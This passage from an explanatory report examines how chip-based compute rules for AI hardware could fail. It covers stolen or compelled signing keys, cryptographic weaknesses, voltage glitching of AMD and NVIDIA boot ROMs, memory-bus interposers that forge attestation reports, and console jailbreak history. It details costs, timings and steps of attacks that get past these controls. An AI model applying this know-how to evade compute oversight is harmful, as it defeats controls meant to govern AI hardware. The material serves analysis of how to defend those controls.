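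A licensing scheme gives its adversaries many signatures to study. In Petrie's off-switch design, which uses ECDSA, each chip might have a thousand security blocks that each need two licences a day. An owner of 10,000 chips would collect 20 million signatures a day from the regulator. If *k*, the secret number generated for each signature, were biased, the owner might be able to use those signatures to recover the signing key.

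### Ways to protect a key

A careful manufacturer keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates signatures internally and never releases the key. An HSM might have kept thieves from copying MSI's keys, but it signs whatever an authorised system submits. In 2020 attackers got into the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, and added a backdoor to a program before the company signed it, so they didn't need the key. About 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoored update, which had a valid signature.

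HSMs can fail or be destroyed by fire, so keys need backups. Petrie points out that the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licence key, and recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places. Each additional copy could also be stolen.

Several parties can share the job of signing. For licences, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Suppose there are three regulators and each has a 5% chance of having its key stolen during the chips' working life. If one regulator signs alone, the risk is 5%. If any two of the three must sign, the risk is the chance that at least two keys are stolen, which is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Two-of-three signing also keeps working if one regulator loses its key or refuses to sign.

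That calculation assumes the thefts are independent. Three regulators that buy the same model of hardware security module and hire the same contractor could lose all three keys to one attacker.

Chips already in use could benefit from shared signing. In a threshold scheme, each party holds a share of a single key, and enough parties together can produce an ordinary signature without anyone ever holding the whole key. The chip checks that signature as it always did, so NVIDIA could divide the key for its existing GPUs without changing the GPUs. However, someone would have to destroy the original key and every backup, and outsiders would have to trust that this had been done.

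If each of 100 batches of chips has its own key, as Petrie proposes for his off-switch, a stolen key unlocks 1% of the chips. This helps only if a thief can't steal the keys all at once, and a single breach at MSI exposed keys for dozens of products.

A signature can also cover a chip's device ID, so that the signed file works on that chip only. Apple does this with iPhone system software. Tying files to a chip wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the key, since they could sign a file for each chip. But it would limit the damage from accidents such as NVIDIA's release of a driver that turned off the mining limit, because a leaked test version would unlock only the test chip it was signed for.

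### Cancelling a leaked key

A chip can leave the factory with hashes of several verification keys, say A, B, C and D, and a fuse for each key that can cancel it. The manufacturer signs firmware with A. If A leaks, the manufacturer signs the next release with B, and that release burns A's fuse. The chip then rejects everything signed with A, including any firmware signed by whoever obtained the key. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation as a function of the separate security chip that checks the GPU's firmware.

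Like rollback protection, revocation by fuse depends on the owner installing the new release. An owner with a copy of the thief's firmware would install that instead, which would leave A's fuse unblown. Revocation therefore protects customers who want it and every chip that hasn't yet left the factory.

Refusing to renew licences for chips that still trust key A works less well than it does against a firmware flaw, because an owner with a ready-made file can load it in minutes and doesn't have to develop an attack before the current licence runs out.

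### Insiders and compelled signatures

An employee of the manufacturer may not need to steal the key. Petrie raises the possibility that such an employee could put a backdoor in genuine firmware or get an altered version signed. The backdoor is more useful to a chip owner who wants to avoid detection, because the firmware's hash would be on the manufacturer's list of reference measurements, so it would pass attestation.

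Requiring two employees to approve each signature makes bribery harder, but both may approve a file without being able to see what is in it. A regulator that co-signed firmware would have the same problem. It would need to read the source code, which chip makers guard closely, then compile it independently and check that the hash matched that of the file it was signing.

Governments can demand signatures openly. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of the iPhone's software so that the FBI could make unlimited guesses at the passcode on a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. No court settled whether the government could have forced Apple to sign.

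A government could make the same demand of an AI chip maker, to lift a rule for a favoured customer or to stop a rival country's chips. A compelled signature would verify on the chip just like a voluntary one. If the signers were in several countries, one government couldn't do this alone, which is part of the argument over who should hold the keys.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A signature scheme can also fail without a key leak if someone finds a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Better programming won't remove these weaknesses. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate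 threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The American government had announced the discoveries three days earlier in two notices. A statement from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the work, reported that the work did not break RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

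If that report is right, the RSA-3072 signatures on the firmware of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs should also be safe for now, because NIST estimates that the best public attack on RSA-3072 takes about 65,000 times as much work as one on RSA-2048. A result that "did not break" RSA could still have reduced the work needed to break it, though. The companies haven't disclosed whether elliptic curves are affected, which matters for Caliptra and Petrie's off-switch because both use ECDSA.

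Reassurances to the public are also a poor guide for compute rules. Someone attacking online banking by brute force has to break a separate key for each bank, whereas a chip owner trying to escape a rule needs only one forged signature for all the chips of a model and may have a data center full of processors to compute it.

The best public measure of how much computation a forgery takes comes from 1024-bit RSA, a key size that NIST no longer allows for new signatures. In September 2026, researchers forged such signatures without finding the private key. This took 1,380 core-years (one processor core running for 1,380 years), spread over five months. Schneier (2026) noted that the method dates from 2007 and that only the implementation was new. It worked only on signatures without padding, the fixed filler that normally goes around a hash before signing.

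Antipov (2026) reported in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that Google DeepMind's AI agents repeated the forgery in November using 391 core-years of computation. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, and the calculation ran for 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation rather than new mathematics. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years.

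The attacker must first get the real key to sign about four billion chosen values. DeepMind got these signatures from software that imitated a signing device. Padding does not protect against the attack if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in each block, but the attack fails if the signing device hashes each message itself. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that the September method also lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses.

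A chip's owner can't send requests to the manufacturer's firmware signing system, so this attack doesn't threaten NVIDIA's GPUs. A licensing regulator is more exposed because it signs licenses for chip owners. If the regulator used RSA for Petrie's off-switch design, the owner of 10,000 chips could submit four billion requests in 200 days. The regulator would need to hash every request inside its HSM, and should certainly not use a 1024-bit key.

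DeepMind's other result, a way to share preparatory work when factoring many 1024-bit keys, is relevant to using a separate key for each batch. The preparation takes roughly as much work as breaking one key, and each key then takes about a thirtieth as much. Breaking 30 batch keys would therefore take about as much work as breaking two individually, although nobody has implemented the method. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, noted that 2048-bit and larger keys remain secure.

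### Why a chip cannot change its first signature scheme

A boot ROM contains the code for checking one signature scheme, or perhaps two, and unlike a bank's software, it can't be updated to use another after the chip is made. Spare key slots in the fuses don't help, because they hold more keys for the same scheme.

A manufacturer can switch the later boot stages to a stronger signature scheme, because the code that checks them is in updatable firmware. But an attacker who can forge a signature on the first mutable code can replace that code, and the stronger check with it. NVIDIA's Foundation Security Processor uses RSA-3072 to check the next loader. If that check is in the processor's updatable firmware, NVIDIA could replace it, but it can't change the scheme the processor's boot ROM uses to check that firmware.

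A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports results from Google and the start-up Oratomic suggesting that this could happen sooner than many scientists predicted. Most signature users can wait and switch schemes just in time, but Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* treats some signatures as more urgent, such as those whose public keys are fixed. If signatures can be forged by 2030, an attacker could unlock an AI chip sold in 2026 that may still be useful in 2031.

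### Post-quantum signatures in Caliptra

Caliptra, the open root of trust, now includes a replacement signature scheme, ML-DSA. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that version 2.1 has circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, two NIST post-quantum standards, with protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or timing. ML-KEM is for agreeing on secret keys, so only ML-DSA is relevant to checking firmware. Its security relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

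Under the Caliptra specification, the 2.x boot ROM checks two signatures on Caliptra's own firmware, one ECDSA and one post-quantum. The chip maker chooses the post-quantum scheme, which can be ML-DSA or LMS, an older scheme that relies only on hash functions. Both signatures have to be valid, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. The drawback is that an ML-DSA signature at the strength Caliptra uses takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA.

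Requiring two signatures is a sensible precaution because post-quantum schemes are newer and fewer people have tried to break them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, but the attack doesn't carry over to ML-DSA.

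LMS doesn't rely on lattices, but it has a problem similar to Sony's. Its signing key is a large collection of one-time keys, and signing two different files with the same one can let an attacker forge a signature on a third. The manufacturer has to keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used, even when it restores an HSM from a backup.

Petrie takes the precaution further by giving the security blocks on one chip different schemes, some of them post-quantum. Other blocks would use a secret key shared with the regulator, and a few would use no cryptography. Each block without cryptography holds 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. Every month the block selects 50 of them at random, and the regulator sends those bits as the licence. After five years an owner might have seen half the secret, so they would know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest. Trying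 all 2^25 combinations would take about a year if the block allows one try a second. An attacker can extract a shared secret from the chip, a risk that signatures avoid. Petrie would therefore give each block a different secret, so that extracting one unlocks only one block.

Post-quantum signatures do not help Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, whose boot ROMs are already fixed in silicon. A post-quantum signing key is also as easy to steal as an older one.

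## How do people with the chip in their hands get past the signature check?

A stronger signature scheme doesn't help if the chip doesn't act on the result of the check. The mathematics ensures that an altered file fails the check, but the processor still has to execute an instruction to reject it. Processors make mistakes when their power, clock or temperature leaves the range they were built for, and someone who holds the chip can cause those mistakes on purpose. Engineers call this fault injection, or glitching when the disturbance lasts only an instant.

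### Why a disturbed processor makes mistakes

A processor works in steps set by its clock. Between ticks, signals travel through chains of logic gates, and at each tick small storage cells called registers capture whatever value has arrived. Designers leave enough time for the slowest signal to arrive, plus a margin.

Gates slow down when the supply voltage falls, so a brief dip can make a signal arrive late and cause a register to capture an old or half-finished value. He, Su and Yang (2025) explain in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* that an attacker can get the same effect by altering the clock so that the register captures its value too early. Heat also slows the gates, and a pulse from a small coil held near the chip lowers the voltage in one region. Laser light creates charge in the silicon that can flip a bit directly.

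The wrong value may be a number, but it may also be part of an instruction. The processor may then add two numbers wrongly, fail to store a result, or skip an instruction altogether. The end of a signature check looks roughly like this:

1. Compare the hash from the signature with the hash of the firmware.
2. If they differ, jump to the code that stops the chip.
3. Start the firmware.

If a fault makes the processor skip step 2, it continues to step 3 and runs the firmware, even though the check correctly found the signature invalid. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or break any cryptography.

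Careful programming doesn't remove the problem either. Petrie and Aarne note that the security code on NVIDIA's GPU controllers appears to be formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. But such a proof assumes that the processor executes every instruction correctly.

### How repetition makes a rare fault dependable

Most attempts fail because the disturbance is too weak to have any effect or so strong that it crashes the chip. The attacker then restarts the chip and tries again.

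Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *E* be the expected number of attempts. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* is then back at the beginning, so

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*

which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and the attacker makes one attempt a second, the attack takes 100,000 seconds on average, or about 28 hours. An unlucky attacker waits longer. The chance of having failed *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is still 37% after 28 hours but falls to 5% after three and a half days. A small circuit can do all of this unattended.

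The rate of attempts matters as much as *p*. A glitch that works once in 10,000 tries, at 100 tries a second, succeeds every 100 seconds on average. A glitch that works once in 100 tries but allows only one try every three seconds takes three times as long. This makes the boot ROM an attractive target, because it runs as soon as the chip gets power and an attacker only has to restart the chip to try again.

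Attackers can also raise *p*. At first they don't know when to disturb the chip or how strongly, so they try combinations at random. After one success they search only near the settings that worked.

### AMD's Secure Processor

In the AMD attack described earlier, Shen and Qin took over the AMD Secure Processor through a software flaw. Five years before that, Buhren and Krachenfels had taken it over with a voltage glitch on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021).

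The Secure Processor's boot ROM loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM. The researchers put their own public key into the flash chip and signed their own firmware with the matching private key. They then briefly lowered the Secure Processor's supply voltage while the ROM was checking the public key. When the ROM wrongly accepted the key, the firmware passed the later signature checks without another voltage drop, because its signature was valid under that key.

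The attackers had to open the server and solder wires to the motherboard, but they didn't have to open the chip or know the ROM's code. Their equipment cost about $42, with $30 for a microcontroller to deliver the glitches and $12 for a device to rewrite the flash chip. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took under four hours, and on each of the three processors an automatic search first succeeded within six hours.

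After they narrowed the settings, the average wait was 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. Each attempt took a little over three seconds. In the final run on Zen 3, six of 4,653 attempts succeeded, so *p* was about 0.13%, and the formula predicts an average wait of 41 minutes, close to the measured average. They caution that successes came unevenly, so the formula can't give a reliable worst case.

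The effect lasts only until the next restart, so an attacker has to repeat the glitch every time the server starts to keep running altered firmware. But the microcontroller is small enough to stay inside the server's case, and with minor changes it could perform the glitch without another computer. A data center server may run for months between restarts, so its owner would hardly notice an extra 46 minutes at startup.

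The attack also yields secrets, which the attacker needs to extract only once. Each AMD chip has its own endorsement key for signing attestation reports. Someone who has this key can't load altered firmware on another chip, but can sign reports that look as if they came from a genuine AMD processor. An attacker can therefore buy one processor, extract its key on a bench, and sign false reports for machines elsewhere. Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted the root secret behind AMD's versioned keys, by giving their own firmware the version number 255, and made the chip decrypt a key that protected Zen 3 firmware. AMD presumably ships the same encrypted files to every chip of that generation, so breaking one chip was enough to let outsiders read them.

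AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed that later chips mix a hash of the firmware, instead of its version number, into the attestation key, so that an attacker's firmware would receive a key that no verifier recognises. NVIDIA's H100 already works this way. One drawback is that every update changes the key, even an update unrelated to security. The method also protects only the attestation reports and doesn't stop the chip from running altered firmware.

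### NVIDIA's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is a 2016 NVIDIA processor for cars and other embedded devices, and Tesla used it in its driver-assistance computer. It isn't a data-center GPU, but NVIDIA wrote its boot ROM. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers got past the boot ROM.

Attackers bypassed the signature check on an NVIDIA chip by opening a second loader in its boot ROM. NVIDIA uses this loader for testing, and it runs any code it receives over a serial connection without checking a signature. The ROM reads the fuses to find out whether the chip is a test chip or a finished product, and it is meant to open the test loader only on a test chip. A voltage glitch during that decision opened the loader on a finished product.

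A fuse is permanent, but the instruction that acts on it can still fail. This matters for licensed AI chips because their makers will also want test chips that run without a licence. If both use the same silicon and the firmware reads a fuse to tell them apart, a glitch during that check might give an owner the test chip's privileges.

The researchers needed physical access to the circuit board so they could modify it, along with inexpensive equipment that anyone can buy. Their automatic search ran for about eight hours before the first success. Once they knew where to look, the attack worked in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They had to repeat it every time the device started, but the delay was short enough that a small implant could do this without the user noticing. A group called Team Xecuter had already made such an implant for the Nintendo Switch.

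Once their own code was running at the highest privilege, the researchers copied the whole boot ROM and extracted the keys that decrypt the next loader. The ROM is the same in every X2, and NVIDIA supplies that loader to all of its customers, so the decrypted code is useful for attacking other X2 chips. The keys can decrypt firmware but not sign it, so running altered firmware on another X2 still requires a glitch.

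Reading the ROM can still lead to an attack that needs no glitch. On the Tegra X1, the chip before the X2, attackers used a voltage glitch to read the protected boot ROM and found a software flaw that let them run unauthorised code on any chip of that model. An owner of AI chips could do the same.

NVIDIA repeated the X2 experiment and confirmed that fault injection affects that chip and earlier ones, but said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The researchers found some support for this in leaked source code for a revised version of the X1, which contained most of the standard software defences, while the X2 had none. The X2's ROM can load small corrections from fuses, a partial exception to the rule that a boot ROM never changes. However, NVIDIA has published nothing about this feature, and the researchers concluded that firmware patches could not easily stop the attack.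 For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested that device makers cover the circuit board with tough resin or metal shielding.

These two studies show what an attacker would try on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, because the Foundation Security Processor in those GPUs also starts from a boot ROM that checks the next piece of firmware, and the owner controls the power supply. The studies don't show that these GPUs have the same weakness.

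### Lasers, needles and ion beams

Voltage glitching disturbs a large part of the chip at once, which limits its precision. More expensive tools can aim. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an overview of fault injection, compared published prices and results:

| Method | Estimated cost of equipment | Success rate in a published experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitching | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
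| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

The success rates come from different experiments on different chips, so they are only a rough guide. The AMD attack succeeded far less than 1.4% of the time but was still practical.

An electromagnetic pulse affects only a small region, and an attacker can use one without modifying the circuit board. A laser is more precise, but the attacker first has to expose the silicon. The first laser fault attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer and caused random faults. Laboratories have since used lasers to flip chosen bits.

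Smaller transistors make it harder to hit a single bit with a laser. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which lasers flipped single bits in chips with 350-, 90- and 45-nanometre technology, with some limitations at 45. Today's AI chips are much denser. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or roughly 100 per square micrometre. Silicon is transparent only to infrared light, which lenses can't easily focus to a spot much smaller than a micrometre, so a laser would hit dozens of transistors at once. That would make it hard to flip one particular bit, but it may not stop an attacker who only needs an instruction to fail, because many different faults can cause that.

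Small transistors give little protection against voltage glitches because a glitch doesn't need to hit a particular spot. NVIDIA's Tegra X2 uses a 16-nanometre process, much smaller than those in the laser experiments, but a cheap voltage glitch still defeated it.

An attacker can also use a side-channel attack, which measures the chip without disturbing it. The current a chip draws and the radio waves it gives off vary slightly with the data it handles, so an attacker who records many operations and compares them statistically can sometimes work out a secret key. This doesn't help against the signature check itself, which uses only a public key, but a chip that enforces a compute rule may hold secrets worth stealing, such as its device identity key, a firmware decryption key, or a secret it shares with the regulator.

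In microprobing, the attacker removes the package and touches the chip's internal wires with very fine needles to read the signals. A focused ion beam, a tool that chip makers use for repairs, can cut a wire or deposit a new one. An attacker could use it to reach buried wiring or to disconnect a tamper sensor. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had read protected data from an Infineon security chip after months of work with such tools. In chips made with the latest processes, the thinnest wires are a few tens of nanometres across and lie beneath many other layers, so the work is slower and destroys more chips.

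These methods are better suited to extracting information from one chip than to modifying thousands. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) warns that attackers can photograph a chip's fuses, and recommends a physically unclonable function instead. This is a circuit that derives the same key at every start from tiny accidental differences between transistors, so the key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. Probing most circuits of this type should destroy the differences that produce the key, though Bellemare says their limits need more study. The circuit would protect a chip's identity key but not the signature check, because an attacker can glitch the check without knowing a secret.

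### Tapping the wires to the memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption behind confidential computing. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and gives the attacker access to the signals passing between them.

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can't decrypt a value directly but can tell when it appears again. An earlier version of Intel's protection, for personal computers, didn't have this weakness but could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of the protection to cover a terabyte.

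WireTap is an attack on Intel servers that use the older DDR4 memory. The researchers wrote known values to memory and built a dictionary of their encrypted forms (Keysight, 2025). They used it to extract the key that signs the server's attestation reports. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics and had the key within 45 minutes.

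*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000 using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal recorder, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also modified the server's operating system, as any owner could, so that the data they wanted would pass through the memory module they were watching.

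They attacked Intel's key while the processor was signing with it. ECDSA, the signature scheme whose misuse exposed Sony's key, needs a new secret number *k* for each signature. To compute with *k*, the processor fills a table with precalculated points, then reads one entry for every few bits of *k*. The researchers matched encrypted values to tell which entries the processor had read, and so recovered *k* piece by piece. As in the PlayStation case, knowing *k* gave them the signing key, though here they needed only one signature.

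The machine passed Intel's checks as fully up to date and trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence against such attacks switched on.

Battering RAM was a cheaper attack, using an interposer that cost under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers took part. The device behaves normally until the researchers flip a switch. It then redirects requests for protected addresses to locations they control, which lets them corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory.

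### Whether these attacks forge a GPU's report

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA GPUs. When a customer rents a GPU with confidential computing, the server's processor and the GPU each produce a report. The processor's report is supposed to guarantee that the software talking to the GPU runs in a protected environment. Chuang and colleagues forged that report, then presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without any protection.

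The attack used a report borrowed from a real GPU, which is a weaker result than extracting a GPU's key or altering its firmware. The technique would also be hard to use on the GPU's own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and has no socket for an interposer.

This attack would not defeat an offline licence, because the licence names one chip. An owner who submits another chip's report gets a licence for that other chip. A regulator that compares the device identity in each report with its list of sold chips should also notice the substitution.

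Proof of what a chip computed is more vulnerable. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records that would show how an AI model was trained. EQTY Lab's approach relies on keys in the server's processor as well as the GPU. An owner who can extract the processor's key with $1,000 of equipment can sign a false record. The verification CNAS proposed for training runs has the same weakness when the protected area is in this kind of processor.

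### Defences inside the chip

The simplest defence against glitching is to check the signature more than once. In the Zen 3 attack, a single fault succeeded about once in 776 attempts of about three seconds each, an average wait of 41 minutes. If the ROM repeated the check and the attacker needed two independent faults in the same start, the expected number of attempts would be 776² and the average wait about 22 days. A third check that required a third independent fault would raise the wait to 46 years.

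In practice the faults aren't fully independent. One disturbance may disrupt two checks that run close together, and attackers have used several glitches in a row to get past the loader of a common microcontroller. Attackers may also tune a glitch to make it more reliable. On the Tegra X2, a glitch that had succeeded twice in about eight hours later worked within seconds. If tuning raises the chance of each fault to one in ten, getting past three checks takes only about 1,000 attempts.

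Random delays make a glitch harder to time. If the check is equally likely to happen at any of 1,000 moments and the glitch must hit the right one, success takes 1,000 times as long on average. An attacker who can recognise the check from the chip's power use can recover some of that time.

Programmers can also choose values for the check's result that a fault is unlikely to swap. If 0 means "invalid" and 1 means "valid", flipping one bit turns a refusal into an approval. If the two values are long patterns that differ in 16 bits, a fault has to flip exactly those 16. Counters can confirm that the processor ran every step in order. Buhren and Krachenfels consider such measures promising because they don't depend on how the attacker causes the fault. But they note that nobody has a model that covers every possible fault, so programmers can't test against all of them.

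Hardware can detect when an attacker disturbs the chip's clock or voltage. He and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a copy of the clock's normal pulse width and compares it with each real pulse. If the attacker changes the clock, the real pulse no longer matches the copy. If the attacker lowers the voltage, the circuit that makes the copy slows down along with the rest of the chip, which also causes a mismatch. The monitor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle, before the attacker can use the result.

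On a test chip made with 65-nanometre technology, the monitors detected all twelve kinds of clock glitch the researchers had identified, as well as faults caused by voltage, electromagnetic pulses and temperature. Detecting all twelve kinds takes a pair of monitors, each occupying 1,500 square micrometres. A thousand pairs would therefore cover three square millimetres, less than 0.4% of the area of an H100, and newer technology would shrink them, so the area they take up is a weak reason to leave them out.

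This is good evidence that a monitor can notice a disturbance. To protect a compute rule, the chip must also respond correctly, for example by resetting, and that response mustn't depend on an instruction that a glitch can skip. The monitor also has to tolerate normal variation. AI chips draw hundreds of watts and their load changes abruptly, so a very sensitive monitor might interrupt legitimate work. A designer could make it strict during start-up, when most of the chip is idle, and relax it later, but a licence meter that runs all day would then have weaker protection than the boot ROM.

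Detecting laser attacks requires separate sensors. He et al. cite designs that add 3% to 28% to the area of the circuit they protect, and argue that such sensors are enough to stop most laser attacks because of how much more the attacker then has to spend. NVIDIA has patented a voltage detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor the other supplies. Buhren and Krachenfels call it promising but warn that a particular detector may miss glitches of certain shapes.

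Game consoles show more clearly how well such defences last against determined attackers, who eventually glitched both the Xbox 360 and the Xbox One.

### Why vendors leave physical attack out

Intel and AMD don't plan to mitigate the memory-bus attacks. Intel's statement on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope for its own protection and rules out mitigations. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so servers already sold will keep the weakness. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA doesn't claim its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering either.

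The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, points out that the largest cloud companies protect their buildings with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so a stranger can't walk in and attach an interposer. Intel has proposed a signed statement in which the company running a server confirms that it controls the machine, which would let a customer who trusts that company rely on its physical security.

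With a compute rule, the guards work for the person trying to break it, so a signed statement that the owner controls the machine would only confirm that the rule-breaker controls it.

Chip makers defend against physical attack when they expect users to try it. Smartcard makers began hardening their products around 2000, because criminals could take a bank card home and experiment on it. NVIDIA says it has also hardened its newer Tegra chips, which go into devices that users hold. A regulator that wanted a data-center GPU to enforce a rule would have to ask explicitly for protection against physical attack and have someone test it, because confidential computing, the closest feature, comes with no guarantee of that protection.

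## How long did locked game consoles and phones resist attack?

Console makers, like smartcard makers, expect owners to attack their products. They often sell the console at little profit and earn their money on games, so they want every console to refuse copied games and unapproved software for as long as people use it. Some owners have spent years trying to get past the lock. Phone makers face similar attacks. Together, consoles and phones provide the best public record of how long secure boot lasts when the person holding the chip is trying to defeat it.

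### What counts as a break

Press reports use "hacked" and "jailbroken" for very different achievements. A hacker who runs a home-made program inside one game is still bound by the operating system's limits on that game. A hacker who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, can switch most of those limits off. Many devices also have a hypervisor, a small program beneath the kernel that limits what the kernel can do. Beneath that are the security processor and its boot ROM.

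The table gives the time from a device's first sale to the first public demonstration of unsigned code that controls the kernel or a layer beneath it. The kernel must be the one that runs the device's main software (games, on a console), because a compute rule would also have to control a chip's main work. For consoles that nobody has publicly broken, the time runs to 5 December 2026.

| Console | On sale | Broken | Years | Type of attack | Can an update fix it? | Are later models immune? |
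|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, software flaw | 22 Nov 2005 | 30 Dec 2006 | 1.1 | Flaw in the hypervisor | Yes | Yes, with the update |
| Xbox 360, reset glitch | 22 Nov 2005 | Aug 2011 | 5.8 | Pulse on the reset line | No | Only the last motherboard version |
| PlayStation 3, memory glitch | 11 Nov 2006 | 26 Jan 2010 | 3.2 | Pulse on the memory wires, launched from Linux | Yes, by removing Linux | Yes, the 2009 slim model never ran Linux |
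| PlayStation 3, signing keys | 11 Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | 4.1 | Keys calculated from signatures | Only in part | Late models only |
| Switch, kernel | 3 Mar 2017 | Dec 2017 | 0.8 | Graphics processor used to reach kernel memory | Yes | Yes, with the update |
| Switch, boot ROM | 3 Mar 2017 | 23 Apr 2018 | 1.1 | Flaw in the boot ROM | No | Yes, from mid-2018, but not to glitching |
| Xbox One | 22 Nov 2013 | Early 2026 | 12.3 | Two voltage glitches | No | Yes, to this attack |
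| PlayStation 5 | 12 Nov 2020 | 3 Oct 2022 | 1.9 | Kernel flaw reached through the browser | Yes | No |
| Xbox Series X and S | 10 Nov 2020 | Not broken | 6.1 so far | | | |
| Switch 2 | 5 June 2025 | Not broken | 1.5 so far | | | |

### Xbox 360

Microsoft's hypervisor on the Xbox 360 decided which memory could hold runnable code, and the processor encrypted the hypervisor's own memory. When the kernel wanted something from the hypervisor, it sent a request number *n*. The hypervisor checked that *n* was below 97 and then looked up the address of the matching routine in a table, at position

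table + 4*n*

The check mistakenly tested only the lower 32 bits of *n*, while the lookup used all 64. If an attacker sent *n* = 2^32 + 5, the value passed the check as 5, but the lookup went to an address 4 × 2^32 bytes beyond entry 5. On this processor, the upper bits of an address also determined whether the hardware decrypted what it read. The attacker could therefore make the hypervisor read an unencrypted entry that they had planted and jump to the address it contained.

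An anonymous hacker demonstrated the attack at a conference in Berlin on 30 December 2006. Accounts often date it to 2007 because the hacker gave Microsoft the details on 3 January, Microsoft released a fix on 9 January, and the full description came out on 28 February. Microsoft had introduced the flaw in an update two months before the demonstration, and consoles sold in the first eleven months left the factory without it.

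In 2009 other hackers found a way to start the flawed hypervisor again on many consoles that lacked Microsoft's newest update, which let them exploit the same flaw. This was the rollback problem described earlier, and it occurred even though the console already used fuses to block old software.

The second kind of attack needed no software flaw. In August 2011 the pseudonymous hacker GliGli published the reset glitch. A small added circuit slows the processor, then sends a pulse along its reset line as the bootloader compares two hashes. The pulse is too short to restart the processor, but it can disturb it enough that differing hashes pass as a match. GliGli put the success rate at about one try in four. The circuit retried automatically at each start, so users waited from seconds to a few minutes.

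Microsoft changed the Xbox 360's bootloader through updates, and hackers adjusted the timing of their attack. Only the final motherboard version resisted. In October 2026 the developer Grimdoomer released a software-only method that gets past the hypervisor by exploiting delays in the hard drive, according to Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*.

### PlayStation 3 and Switch

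Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux from launch, but a hypervisor kept Linux away from games and part of the hardware. In January 2010, George Hotz attacked the hypervisor from Linux. His program asked the hypervisor for a piece of memory and then gave it back. As it did, Hotz sent an electrical pulse into the memory wires, so the hypervisor's instruction to cancel his access never took effect. The hypervisor later used the same memory for its own records, which Hotz could then rewrite.

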